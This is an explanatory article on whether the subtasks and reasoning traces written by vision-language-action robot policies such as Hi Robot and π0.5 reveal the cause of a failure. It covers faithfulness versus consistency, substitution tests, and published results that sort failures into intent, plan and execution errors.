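# Can a robot's stated subtasks and written reasoning show where it went wrong?

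## What robot policies write down before they move, and what it could reveal

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction to robot movements. In robotics, a policy is whatever selects the next action. Given an instruction such as "put the plate in the dishwasher", a VLA policy typically outputs a list of numbers specifying how to move a wrist and a gripper. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with words, and train it further on recordings of robots at work so that it outputs motor commands alongside sentences or instead of them. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that expressed movements as text tokens, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Kadam and Parsa's survey of 89 works.

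Some of these policies also generate text between the instruction and the movement. This "intermediate text" may be a subtask, which is a short command for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", or a reasoning trace, which is several sentences or fields that describe the scene, the plan and the next move. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace for a robot that has to move some corn. The trace contains a plan (move to the corn, grasp it, lift it), the current subtask and its reason (move to the corn, because the gripper does not hold it yet), the corn's location, and boxes that mark the objects in the image. Most VLA policies generate no intermediate text. Of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, ten predict something besides actions, and seven of those ten predict language.

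A video of a failed task might show a plate on the floor, but not whether the robot pursued the wrong goal, had the steps in the wrong order or fumbled. Each of these errors needs a different repair. Text the robot wrote just before the failure could show which one occurred, but how far to trust it depends on how the policy gets from the text to the motion.

### From words to motion

Policies for arms and hands now usually produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements (a_t, a_{t+1}, and so on for H time steps) computed in one step. ACT, a 2023 imitation-learning method, introduced chunking, which according to Kadam and Parsa makes small errors compound less. GR00T N1, a humanoid model from NVIDIA, computes a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds. As *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) explains, a controller can execute only the first part of a chunk and then predict again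 from fresh images. This makes the robot more responsive but requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks.

This matters for diagnosis because the policy takes in new information only when it computes a new chunk of movements. If the plate slides while a chunk is running, the remaining movements are still based on where the plate was before. The text may be older than the chunk. MemER, for example, runs its separate planning model about once a second and its movement model about twice a second.

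The planner is the part of a policy that chooses the subtask, and the executor is the part that turns the subtask into movement. They may be two networks or one. In the designs that Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, two separately trained models are connected by an explicit intermediate, which can be a written subtask, a path drawn on the camera image, or a picture of the goal. A monolithic design has a single network, which may still generate a subtask before its actions, as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence does. In a dual-system design, a slow vision-language model passes a set of numbers to a fast action module, so there is no text to read.

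### Three routes to the same action

One formula covers every policy that generates text first. Let g be the instruction, o the observation (camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints), z the intermediate text and a the action chunk. Then

π(a, z | o, g) = π(a | z, o, g) · π(z | o, g)

The second factor on the right, the planner, is the probability that the policy generates the text z, given the scene and the instruction. The first factor, the executor, is the probability that it produces the movement a, given that text, the scene and the instruction. The formula is the product rule of probability, so it holds for any such policy, even one whose movements don't depend on the text. For that policy, π(a | z, o, g) equals π(a | o, g) for every z.

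The executor's factor conditions the action a on the image, the instruction, and the intermediate text z, so each can influence the action. The image and the instruction can do so through the text, by shaping z, which then shapes a. Each can also influence a directly, and these two direct paths are called bypass routes because they skip the text.

Designers can let the original instruction reach the executor only through z. In the general scheme that Kadam and Parsa give for hierarchical policies, the executor receives only images, joint readings and z, so its factor simplifies to π(a | z, o). Other designs also give the executor the instruction directly. The policy in *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicts each action from the observation, the written plan and the original instruction. The planner in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) outputs waypoints for the arm instead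 of words, but its executor also attends to the planner's own image and language input.

In any useful robot, the executor needs direct access to the camera image, because an instruction like "pick up the plate" does not give the plate's exact position. It matters whether the executor uses the image only to locate the plate or also to choose what to do.

A policy can infer nearly everything about its task from images alone when each scene has only one task. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model with the instructions masked. Over 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, this policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a version that received instructions. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop manipulation tasks, it reached 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% on three of the four subsets they used. Each scene in those three subsets goes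 with a single task, so the policy can tell from the image what to do. On the fourth subset, LIBERO-Goal, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, against 97.4% with instructions, because several tasks share the same bowls, stove and drawer.

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory. In the notation used here it is

I(g; a | o) ≤ H(g | o)

The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share, given the image. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is, given the image. When the image alone nearly determines the instruction, the right side is close to zero, so the instruction adds almost no information about the action. The same inequality holds for the intermediate text, given both the image and the instruction: I(z; a | o, g) ≤ H(z | o, g). If the image and instruction already determine the next subtask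 in the demonstrations, as they often will in a tidy dataset, then a policy that ignores its own text can in principle imitate those demonstrations as well as one that follows it. The text may still make the movements easier to learn, but a low training error is not evidence that the policy uses it.

The instruction's direct route to the action computation has its own measurable effect on where the arm goes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, moved the requested object in LIBERO scenes away from its place in the training data and recorded where the gripper first closed. On their stricter count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes, and mostly it went to the old place instead. When they blocked the network's connections between the instruction and the image features, reaches fell from 29 to 0. When they instead blocked the connections between the instruction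 and the action computation, reaches rose from 29 to 64. So the network was using the object's new location from the image, while the direct route was steering the arm towards the old one. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same spot, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked.

The masks in that experiment covered image, instruction and action but no written subtask, so the result doesn't show what π0.5's text does. It does show that a bypass route can carry a wrong decision that stays invisible as long as the scene is familiar. Three of the other models in the study (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) showed the opposite behavior. When asked for a different object in a familiar scene, they returned to the location learned from that scene's usual task.

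### Three ways to fail, and a rule for telling them apart

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the dirty plate in the dishwasher.

- An intent failure is the pursuit of the wrong goal. The robot sets about putting the plate away in the cupboard.
- A plan failure is a choice of wrong steps towards the right goal. The robot carries the plate to the dishwasher and tries to push it in before opening the door.
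- An execution failure is a right step carried out badly. The door is open, the robot reaches for the plate, and the gripper closes on the rim at a bad angle and drops it.

The first category is not sharply defined, because a robot that has mistaken the cupboard for the dishwasher can look just like one that has the wrong goal.

Intermediate text suggests a simple way to diagnose failures: if the text is wrong, the robot failed in planning, either in the goal or in the steps, and if the text is right but the movement is wrong, it failed in execution. This rule is easy to apply to a log file, and much of the case for calling such policies interpretable rests on something like it. But it assumes that the text drives the action and that it records the choice being diagnosed.

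In the first case, a robot generates "open the dishwasher" and then smoothly opens the drawer beside it. Under the rule, this is an execution fault, so engineers collect more demonstrations of dishwasher doors. But the image route may have selected the drawer because similar-looking kitchens were paired with drawer tasks in the training data. If so, the arm carried out a different step well, and the fault was a bad choice that never appeared in the text. Wu and colleagues illustrate a similar case, in which the written plan names the alphabet soup as the next item and the gripper takes the cream cheese. The recording alone doesn't show whether the executor used the word "soup" but mixed up the two packages, or didn't use the word at all.

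The rule can also fail in the other direction. If the text doesn't affect how the robot moves, a wrong subtask can precede a wrong movement without causing it, and better planning text wouldn't correct the movement.

The failure of the second assumption is harder to notice. A text can only help diagnose decisions at its own level of detail or a coarser one. Suppose there is a clean plate and a dirty plate on the counter, the task requires the dirty one, and the robot's text is "pick up the plate". If the robot picks up the clean plate, the text is accurate and the grasp may be precise, but the task fails because of a choice the text didn't specify. A longer trace with a box around the intended plate would have recorded that choice, but probably not the angle of approach, the force of the grip or the moment of release, which are also choices.

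### Faithful, consistent, useful

The first assumption is that the intermediate text is causally faithful, meaning the policy computes the action through it, so changing the text changes the action in the way the new text describes.

The question arose in work on language models. Turpin and colleagues (2023) slipped hints about the answer into questions and found that a model's written reasoning could leave out a hint that had influenced its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut the reasoning short and found that this changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), rewarded small language models for correct final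 answers. Accuracy improved, but for their main model the measured influence of the reasoning on the answer fell on 19 of 40 tasks. Their explanation is that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning. In support of this, training it to answer directly gave similar gains on the tasks where the reasoning had ended up with little influence. A robot policy's written reasoning may likewise have little influence on its actions when the image alone is enough to determine what to do.

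Consistency is a weaker property than causal faithfulness. Scene, text and action are consistent when they agree with one another, for example when there is a plate on the counter, the text is "pick up the plate", and the gripper moves towards the plate. Causal faithfulness requires consistency, but consistency doesn't prove it, because a policy can produce the text and the movement separately from the same image, and the two can still match. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), who train a critic to check a driving policy's reasoning for consistency in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, acknowledge that this limit applies to their own measure. In language models, too, agreement can be a weak sign of causal effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal features active when a model answers directly with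 those active when it answers after reasoning, then removed the shared features to see how far the answer's probability dropped. High overlap between the two sets raised the chance of a large causal effect by only 8% over the baseline.

Wu and colleagues define faithfulness by outcomes, so a robot that writes "pick up the plate", reaches for the plate and drops it counts as unfaithful to its text. This is unhelpful for diagnosis because it groups robots that execute a subtask clumsily with robots that disregard what they wrote. It is better to judge consistency by what the movement aims at. By that standard, a robot that wrote "pick up the plate" acts consistently if it tries to grasp the plate and fails, but not if it grasps the cup.

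Usefulness is separate from both. Intermediate text is useful if it improves a policy's performance, even when it explains nothing about a given movement. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained a policy on reasoning traces but left the traces out of some training examples so that it could also act without them. At test time, the policy generated no reasoning, yet it succeeded about 90% of the time on LIBERO-90, a 90-task part of the benchmark. That matched the policy that wrote a full trace before every action, and both did significantly better than a standard policy that had never trained on reasoning. In the real-robot tests, writing the full trace kept an advantage, so generating the text does help there. But much of the benefit came from training, which improved the policy's internal representations of the scene. A higher success rate after adding reasoning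 is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning determines how the arm moves.

Text can also affect the output without improving it. On one of the question sets that Lanham and colleagues used, written reasoning lowered accuracy by nearly five percentage points, yet it influenced the answers more than it did on four other sets where it raised accuracy.

### The substitution test

To find out whether the text drives the action, an experimenter has to change the text. In a substitution test, the experimenter replaces one stage's output with a known correct or altered version and observes what changes downstream. For intermediate text, the experimenter keeps the scene o and the instruction g fixed, replaces the text z with a different text z′, and compares π(a | z, o, g) with π(a | z′, o, g).

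An engineer can locate a fault by replacing the planner's subtask with a correct one. If a robot keeps failing at a dishwasher task, for example, the engineer can type in the right subtask and run the robot again. If it now succeeds, the planner was the weak part. If it still fails, the problem is probably in the executor, though this test doesn't show whether the executor followed the subtask but performed it badly or never used the text.

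Changing the text can separate those two possibilities. Suppose a plate and a cup are on the counter, and the engineer changes "pick up the plate" to "pick up the cup". If the arm goes to the cup, the text controls that choice. If it still goes to the plate, a bypass route controls the choice, and the subtask log is a poor guide to what this robot will do.

The new text has to name something in the scene and an action the executor has learned, because a strange command may produce a strange movement that tells the engineer very little. The movement also has to change in the way the new text describes. *Fast ECoT* (2025) adapts the truncation method from language models to a robot policy. It forces the policy to act after only the first few steps of its reasoning and measures the distance between that action and the one it produces after the full trace. A large distance shows that the later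 steps matter, but not that their meaning is the reason, since a policy that has never seen an unfinished trace might move differently for that reason alone. The distance was notably small when the policy had not yet generated any reasoning. The paper attributes this to the policy being built from OpenVLA, a model that acted without reasoning.

Substitution also works on the other inputs. Zhang and colleagues moved objects and changed instructions before they cut any connection in the network, and each change revealed a dependence that normal operation had hidden. For a policy with intermediate text, the most informative test pairs a scene that suggests one step with text that commands another.

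Four questions, then, for any policy that generates words before it moves.

1. What does the text contain? A three-word subtask cannot record a choice between two plates, while a trace with object positions can.
2. Where did its training labels come from? Developers commonly have other AI models annotate recordings of finished robot tasks, as Chen and colleagues describe. Such a label is an onlooker's description of a movement that had already happened, and a policy can learn to reproduce both the description and the movement without making the second depend on the first.
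3. Which routes from input to action bypass the text? The image route is always there to some degree. The instruction route is there unless the designers removed it.
4. What has anyone tested? Developers may report that text and action agree, that success rates rose when they added the text, or that the arm obeyed an altered text. Only the last of these bears directly on whether the text drives the movement.

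## Hi Robot: a planner and a controller joined by short commands

Hi Robot is a hierarchical policy whose planner passes short English commands to its executor. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) built it for requests too complicated for a policy trained on simple commands, such as clearing away only the yellowish things on a table, or making a sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. The planner and executor both start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The planner is PaliGemma trained further to output commands. The executor is π0, an earlier VLA policy from Physical Intelligence that adds a module to PaliGemma to generate action chunks.

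### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks the robot to clean up only the trash, but not the dishes.

1. The planner receives the current images from the robot's cameras, together with the user's words. It does not receive the joint positions, and its inputs include no list of the commands it has already given.
2. It generates a command, such as "pick up plastic container". It can add a remark for the user, such as "Sure thing!". The system plays the remark through a speech synthesizer and deletes it from the command.
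3. The executor receives the camera images, the positions of the joints and gripper, and the command. It turns them into action chunks, at a faster rate than the planner runs.
4. After one second the planner runs again on new images. If the user interrupts ("that's not trash"), it runs immediately, taking the interruption into account. Once the robot has dealt with the interruption, the user can signal it to go back to the earlier task.

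The executor never sees the user's original request, so in the previous section's notation its factor is π(a | z, o), without g. (Shi and colleagues note that for a simple, familiar task one could pass the request straight through as the command, but then the text is just the user's own sentence.) If a user asks for "only the trash" at a table one day and "only the dishes" at the same table the next, and the arm behaves differently, the difference must have come through the command, because the request can't reach the arm any other way.

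Images can still influence the controller directly. Physical Intelligence's *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025) explains that π0 learned to clear the whole table, putting trash in the garbage and dishes in a bin. A cluttered table is therefore a cue for the controller to clear everything, whatever the command.

The text also contains little information. Each command covers a skill that lasts one to three seconds, and the planner never outputs the whole plan, so a reader can spot a step in the wrong order only by reading several commands in a row.

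### Requests invented afterwards

The training data started as recordings of people steering the robots through complete tasks by remote control. Annotators cut these recordings into short skills and labeled each one, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce". The team also extracted labels for small movements, such as "move the right arm to the left", from the recorded motions.

The executor learned from these labels which movement goes with which command, but the labels contain no conversation. So the team gave a large vision-language model the images, the label and the labels of the preceding skills, and had it make up something a user might have said just before, along with the robot's reply. For the lettuce, the user's line might be "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The team prompted for several kinds of exchange, including prohibitions, corrections and dietary constraints. It then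 trained the planner to produce the reply and label from the images and request.

In this data, a model invented the requests to fit movements that had already been recorded. For example, an operator picked up a KitKat, and the model later wrote a request from a user in the mood for something sweet. The planner learned to answer that request with "pick up KitKat", but nothing in its training recorded why anyone chose the KitKat. When Hi Robot outputs that command, an engineer can learn the next step from it, but not the reason for the step. The command would be the same whether the planner had worked out that chocolate is sweet or had just named the most common item on the shelf.

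The spoken replies look more like reasons than the commands do, but they deserve less trust. In the training data, a typical reply to a lactose-intolerant user is "Sure, I won't put cheese on it." A model wrote those replies too, and the executor never receives them, so a reply can affect what the robot does only if it influences the commands.

A planner trained only on the human labels, without the invented requests, trailed the full system by 46% and 39% on the two averages that Shi and colleagues report. Its commands fitted the images but ignored the user's constraints. When asked to take only the trash, for example, it commanded "pick up the bowl". So a planner can also learn a shortcut, choosing commands from the image with little regard for the request. Its log would look sensible to anyone who didn't know what the user had asked for.

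### Good commands and finished tasks

Shi and colleagues tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries from a shelf, using single-arm, two-arm and mobile two-arm robots. They ran 20 trials per task for each method, and the person scoring the trials did not know which method was running.

The researchers measured instruction accuracy and task progress. Instruction accuracy is the share of the planner's commands that fit both the user's request and the current scene. Task progress is the share of objects that end up in the right place or arrangement. They compared Hi Robot with π0 alone (the "flat" policy, which has no planner), with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the planner, and with a human expert typing the commands. Every version with a planner used the same executor. Each cell in the table gives the scores published by Physical Intelligence,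 with instruction accuracy first and task progress second, both in percent.

| Task | Flat π0 | GPT-4o as planner | Hi Robot | Human as planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing tables | 36 / 61 | 35 / 63 | 74 / 77 | 100 / 82 |
| Sandwiches | 34 / 42 | 13 / 56 | 83 / 80 | 100 / 92 |
| Groceries | 39 / 28 | 41 / 72 | 72 / 85 | 100 / 93 |
| Average | 36 / 44 | 30 / 64 | 76 / 81 | 100 / 89 |

The accuracy figures for the flat policy were obtained differently from the others, because the policy outputs no commands and the scorer had to guess from the robot's behavior what it was trying to do.

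GPT-4o did badly even though its prompt listed common skills that the executor could perform. It lost track once the robot started moving, labeled everything as a plate or a spoon, and sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full. The last error is a plan failure because the step is impossible at that moment, even if the goal is right.

Shi and colleagues also trained a flat policy on the invented requests, to test whether those requests alone explained Hi Robot's advantage. This policy trailed Hi Robot by 34% and 19% on the two averages and often went back to clearing everything, so generating the command is useful, at least in this system.

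The table has mixed evidence on whether the commands control the arm. The GPT-4o and human columns use the same executor and differ only in the source of the commands, yet average progress is 64% with GPT-4o's commands and 89% with a human's. An executor that ignored its commands couldn't produce that difference. On the sandwich task, however, only 13% of GPT-4o's commands were right, and 56% of the task still got done. Perhaps a few correct commands at the right moments were enough, or perhaps the executor defaulted to building a sandwich from what it saw. Shi and colleagues do report that robots under GPT-4o often reverted to default behavior, such as adding nearly every ingredient.

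The two scores can't settle this because neither measures whether the arm carried out each command. Accuracy measures how well the command matches the request, and progress measures where the objects ended up.

### A human in the planner's seat

To test which failures come from the planner, a human can take its place. If the human gives only commands that the controller was trained to follow, the failures that disappear were the planner's, and those that remain come from somewhere below it.

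Shi and colleagues conclude that the executor performs "nearly flawlessly" under human command, and that failures come more from reasoning than from movement. This is true with GPT-4o as the planner, which fell 36 points short of full progress. Having a human give the commands instead recovered 25 of those points. The opposite appears true with Hi Robot's own planner, which fell 19 points short on average. Human commands recovered 8 of those points, and 11 remained. In table clearing, they recovered only 5 of 23 missing points. The planner accounted for most of the shortfall for sandwiches and, narrowly, for groceries, but a difference of a few points is weak evidence with 20 trials per condition.

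This subtraction is also rough because the expert chose whichever commands seemed most likely to work, which is more than a planner has to do. A person who sees the gripper come in too low can type "go higher", and a person who knows that the robot is bad at one grasp can try to avoid it. Either way, some of the executor's mistakes won't show up in the score. The remaining 11 points are what the executor got wrong under skilled supervision, and it would probably get more wrong under a planner that only gave correct commands. Physical Intelligence later made a similar swap with π0.5.

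### The plastic bowl

In one of the runs that Shi and colleagues illustrate, Hi Robot itself makes a mistake. The user has asked for only the trash, not the dishes. The planner outputs "pick up plastic bowl", and the arm picks up the bowl. The user objects that the bowl isn't trash. The planner runs again and outputs "open gripper", and the robot puts the bowl back down.

The command conflicts with the request, and the executor had no access to the request, so the mistake came from the planner. More demonstrations of grasping bowls would not help.

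It is harder to tell what kind of mistake the planner made. It may have ignored the words "not dishes" and kept clearing the table as usual, which would be an intent failure. Or it may have followed the request but mistaken the bowl for disposable packaging. That would be an understandable perception error, since in this task reusable plastic cups count as dishes and paper cups count as trash. The command "Pick up plastic bowl" is consistent with both explanations. The apology doesn't help distinguish them, because the invented replies in the training data included apologies of this kind.

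The first command also doesn't prove that the text moved the arm. π0 tends to clear bowls, so it might have picked this one up under a different command. The correction is better evidence. With a bowl already in the gripper, π0 would normally carry it to the bin, but the command changed to "open gripper" and the arm released the bowl. This is a single run chosen for a figure, but a proper test would also need a command that names a different movement from the one the scene favors.

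### Commands the executor cannot follow

The diagnosis is much less certain when the command is sensible but the robot still fails. In the human-planner test, such failures count as the executor's, but the result depends on which commands the human is allowed to give.

In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained an executor on nearly 2 million generated commands of several styles, including subtasks, small motions ("move left"), paths for the gripper, and points in the image. A human then acted as planner, waiting at least two seconds between commands. The success rate was close to 100% when the human could use every style, and lower when the human could use only one style at a time with the same executor. Pointing and paths worked best for objects whose names the executor hadn't learned, and small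 motions worked best for tasks about spatial relations. Subtasks, which planners usually write, were not the best style for any group of tasks.

So if the robot still fails when a human does the planning, it doesn't necessarily lack the motor skill. The network may be able to make the movement, but not in response to those words. In another experiment, a general-purpose model did the planning and could use only subtasks. The robot had confused a mushroom with a hammer. The planner could diagnose the mix-up and command the robot to drop the mushroom, but then could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again. With motion commands available, the planner could direct the gripper up and to the right, towards the handle. An engineer reading the subtask log would see a correct goal, a correct step and a failed movement, and might collect more demonstrations of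 grasping hammers, even though the robot's problem was identifying which object was the hammer.

*Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several other causes of the same kind of log. The planner was GPT-5-mini and the executor was a version of π0.5. Told to put a green cube on a purple plate, the robot competently put a can of green beans there instead, because the executor tended to go for larger objects. In another case, the planner's command was to move a sponge that was too wide for the gripper, which no rewording could fix. When a block landed beside its target, the model that reviewed the attempts sometimes attributed the miss to the command's wording and proposed a more exact version, although the problem was control.

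Hi Robot can have the same problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that its two models have no information about each other's abilities beyond the training examples, so the planner has no measure of how well the executor carries out a given command.

Whether a failure is one of planning or execution depends partly on what else the robot could have done. In one of Shah and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to stack any three objects from a table with small blocks, cans and an upturned plate. The planner often started with the three blocks, which the executor could rarely balance. After reviewing its failed attempts, it switched to the cans and the plate, and success rates rose over five attempts with no change to the executor. A toppled stack of blocks would have been an execution failure if the table had held only blocks, but because the cans and the plate were available, it was at least as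 much a planning failure.

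## π0.5: one network that names a subtask and then carries it out

Hi Robot uses separate networks for planning and execution. π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, does both jobs with one network. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained the model to clean kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, using mobile robots with two arms. Given "clean the bedroom", the network generates a subtask such as "pick up the pillow" and then computes the movements for it.

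### Two passes through the same network

Black and colleagues write the model as

π(a, l̂ | o, l) = π(a | o, l̂) · π(l̂ | o, l)

Here l is the user's instruction (g in the earlier general formula) and l̂ is the predicted subtask (z in that formula). The factor for the movement leaves out l, so the instruction affects the movement only through the subtask. If one user asks the robot to clean the bedroom, another asks it to make the bed, and the network generates "pick up the pillow" both times in the same scene, the robot should move the same way, apart from random variation.

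Hi Robot has this property because its executor never receives the request. Whether π0.5 has it depends on the prompt, because the part of the network that computes movements can use any text the prompt contains. In Black and colleagues' overview diagram, the network first takes a high-level prompt and outputs a subtask, then takes a low-level command such as "pick up the pillow" and outputs movements. So the subtask replaces the instruction in the second prompt. If a user puts the instruction there instead, the network outputs movements without any intermediate text.

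The robots have four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The network uses all four to choose the subtask, but only the forward and wrist cameras to compute the movement. Images from the rear camera can therefore affect the movement only through the subtask. Images from the other three can also affect the movement directly, without going through the subtask, so a robot facing an unmade bed might start making it even if the network has named a different subtask.

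The subtask may also be out of date, because the network generates subtasks less often than movements. Each chunk of movement contains 50 actions and lasts about one second, at 50 actions per second. If the robot drops the pillow, the network may compute several more chunks under "place the pillow on the bed" before the text changes.

The movements come from an "action expert", a module of about 300 million parameters attached to a vision-language model of about 2 billion. It uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a movement in small steps. In training, the team mixed a recorded chunk a with noise ω:

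a^τ = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω, with τ between 0 and 1

The mixture is all noise at τ = 0 and the recorded movement at τ = 1. The action expert learns to predict ω − a, the noise minus the movement. At run time it starts from pure noise and uses these predictions to turn the noise into a movement in ten steps. At each step it also uses the features that the vision-language model has computed from the images and the subtask.

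Information flows only from the vision-language model to the action expert, and the network generates the subtask text first, so the subtask can't describe a movement already computed for that chunk. But the subtask and the movement could still be derived separately from the same image. Both passes also use the same vision-language weights, so if the network mistakes a laundry basket for a trash bin, the subtask and the movement can both be wrong in the same way. An engineer who checked only whether the arm had followed the text would then find nothing wrong.

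### Labels from before and after the movement

The training data for the home robots included about 400 hours of recordings from about 100 homes. Black and colleagues had people label the subtasks in all the recordings of multi-step tasks, including those from other robots. The network learned to predict each subtask label from the scene and the overall command, and to predict the movement from the scene and the label. It also learned to predict boxes around the relevant objects before it generated the subtask. Logging these boxes could show which of two plates the network had picked out when the subtask was only "pick up the plate".

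These labels describe movements that had already happened. For the second training stage, experts also guided a robot through household tasks by naming one subtask at a time, which the trained executor then carried out. These "verbal instructions" record a person's choice of the next step before the robot moved, but they made up only about 11% of the subtask examples for the mobile robots.

They also contain information about which commands this executor can carry out, because a person who sees a command fail will probably try another. Hi Robot's planner had no such feedback. But this training can also make the log less exact, since the planner may give a command that works instead of one that describes the goal more precisely. For example, the network might usually say "pick up the plate" even when only the dirty plate will do.

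### When the network skips the subtask

Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the subtask. They tested each one in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data, on four tasks: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Their standard evaluation has ten trials per task, or 40 per method. The score is the share of possible points earned. In the drawer task, for example, the robot gets one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer.

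| Source of the subtask at run time | What differs in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 itself | Nothing (full training) | Best |
| None: the executor gets the instruction | Nothing (full training) | Second best |
| Human expert | Nothing (full training) | Below π0.5's own planner |
| π0.5 without verbal instructions | Planner lacks this data | Significantly worse than the full model |
| π0.5 without web data | Planner lacks this data | Significantly worse than the full model |
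| None: the executor gets the instruction | No subtask data | Significantly worse than the full model |
| GPT-4, with a list of common subtasks | Planner not trained on robot data | Worst |

As with Hi Robot, every planner had the same executor but the scores differed, so the subtasks clearly affect the movement. The robot did worse with GPT-4's subtasks than with no subtask.

But the executor could do most of the task without being given subtasks. Given only "place the dishes in the sink", it had to get from one dish to the next by itself, and it came second. Black and colleagues conclude that generating the subtask helps somewhat, but that including subtasks in the training data already provides much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues found something similar with longer reasoning traces. So the network can select steps while computing the movement, without those choices being recorded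 in text.

These two results are compatible if the executor has a default sequence of steps that the subtask can override. The arm would do much the same without a subtask that matches the default, but a subtask that conflicts with it can change what the arm does, for better or worse. The most informative lines in a π0.5 log are therefore those where the subtask names an action the scene doesn't suggest and the arm does it anyway. The comparison doesn't show how often that happens, because Black and colleagues scored finished steps, not whether the arm followed each subtask.

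The π0.5 paper also tested whether the robot follows a user's instructions. The robot was told to move one of five objects on a kitchen counter, such as the scissors, to a drawer or the sink. The requested object was farther away than the others, so a policy that couldn't interpret the command would pick it only about 20% of the time. π0.5 picked the right object slightly more often than an improved version of π0, and much more often than the original π0. This shows that a user's words can determine which object the arm goes to, but the test didn't include cases where a subtask generated by the model conflicted with the scene.

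The full model and the version without run-time subtasks may also have nearly tied because of the tasks tested. Putting an item in a drawer leaves few choices of order, since the drawer has to be open first. Cleaning a whole room for 10 to 15 minutes, which π0.5 can also do, leaves many more, so the text might matter more there. In their task-by-task analysis, Black and colleagues call high-level inference "critical" for the drawer and dishes tasks, but their evidence is the worse performance of a version that had no subtasks in training either. Only the version with full training shows how much the robot loses by skipping the text at run time, and that version came second overall.

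π0.5's own planner unexpectedly outscored the human expert, whom Black and colleagues had included as an "oracle" to mark the best score a planner could reach. The human even ranked below the version that got no subtasks. With Hi Robot, the human had done better than the model's planner. Perhaps π0.5's planner had learned which subtasks suit its executor, or perhaps the person reacted more slowly or used less familiar wording. With 40 trials per method, the ranking could also be due to chance.

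Using a human planner is therefore an even less precise test here than with Hi Robot. If a person's sensible commands produce worse results than the network's own, some of those failures occur because the commands don't suit the executor.

### Two studies that sorted π0.5's failures

Two 2026 studies of π0.5 seem to disagree about what goes wrong. In one, every failure in a set of 20 trials came from language, while in the other, nearly all failures involved poor execution.

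*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pretrain action experts and uses π0.5 for comparison. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks, with 30 demonstrations for each. One was to put items in a storage box and close it, and the other was to pick up an object and place it on a plate. π0.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task alone. They then combined the two instructions into a single prompt to put the red tea bag in the box, close the box, and then put the pepper on the blue plate. All the objects had appeared in training.

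π0.5 failed all 20 of these "task-chaining" trials. Xu and colleagues classed 12 failures as task identification, meaning that the robot carried out the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and 8 as grounding errors, meaning that it got the relevant object or place wrong within a task. In a typical failure, the robot put the objects from both tasks into the storage box and stopped. A policy trained with their own method succeeded in 13 of the 20 trials.

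When the researchers gave π0.5 the same two instructions one at a time, it did about as well as their policy. This "coaching" is a substitution test, because a person decides, instead of the model, when to move on to the next task. The arm could do both tasks, so the problem in the chained trials was choosing what to do next. In the terms of the dishwasher example, most of the failures in those trials were plan failures.

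*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested π0.5 and three other policies on a low-cost tabletop arm with imprecise motors and loose joints. Yu and Qiu fine-tuned each policy on 100 demonstrations per task and ran 20 trials per task. π0.5 moved a pen from left to right in 19 of 20 trials, put a pen in a holder in 13 and packed snacks into a box in 11, but sorted colored blocks correctly in only 2. It had the highest overall success rate of the four policies and the highest recovery rate, recovering from 8 of 26 mid-task failures.

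| | Xu and colleagues, chained tasks | Yu and Qiu |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30 per task | 100 per task |
| Instruction in the test | Two trained tasks joined in one new prompt | One fixed instruction per task |
| π0.5's failures | 20 of 20 trials | 35 of 80 trials |
| Language or "semantic" failures | 20 of 20 | 16 of 35 (45.7%) |
| Execution failures | 0 of 20 | 91.4% |
| Categories | One per failure | Often several per failure |

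Yu and Qiu count only one category as semantic, "state mismatch", in which the robot continues as though the scene were different from what it is. Their example is a robot that misses its grasp and then carries on as if it were holding the object. Many engineers would call that an execution failure followed by a failure to notice it. Among the four policies, π0.5 had the lowest rate of state mismatch, and ACT, which has no pretrained vision-language model, had the highest, at 98.1%.

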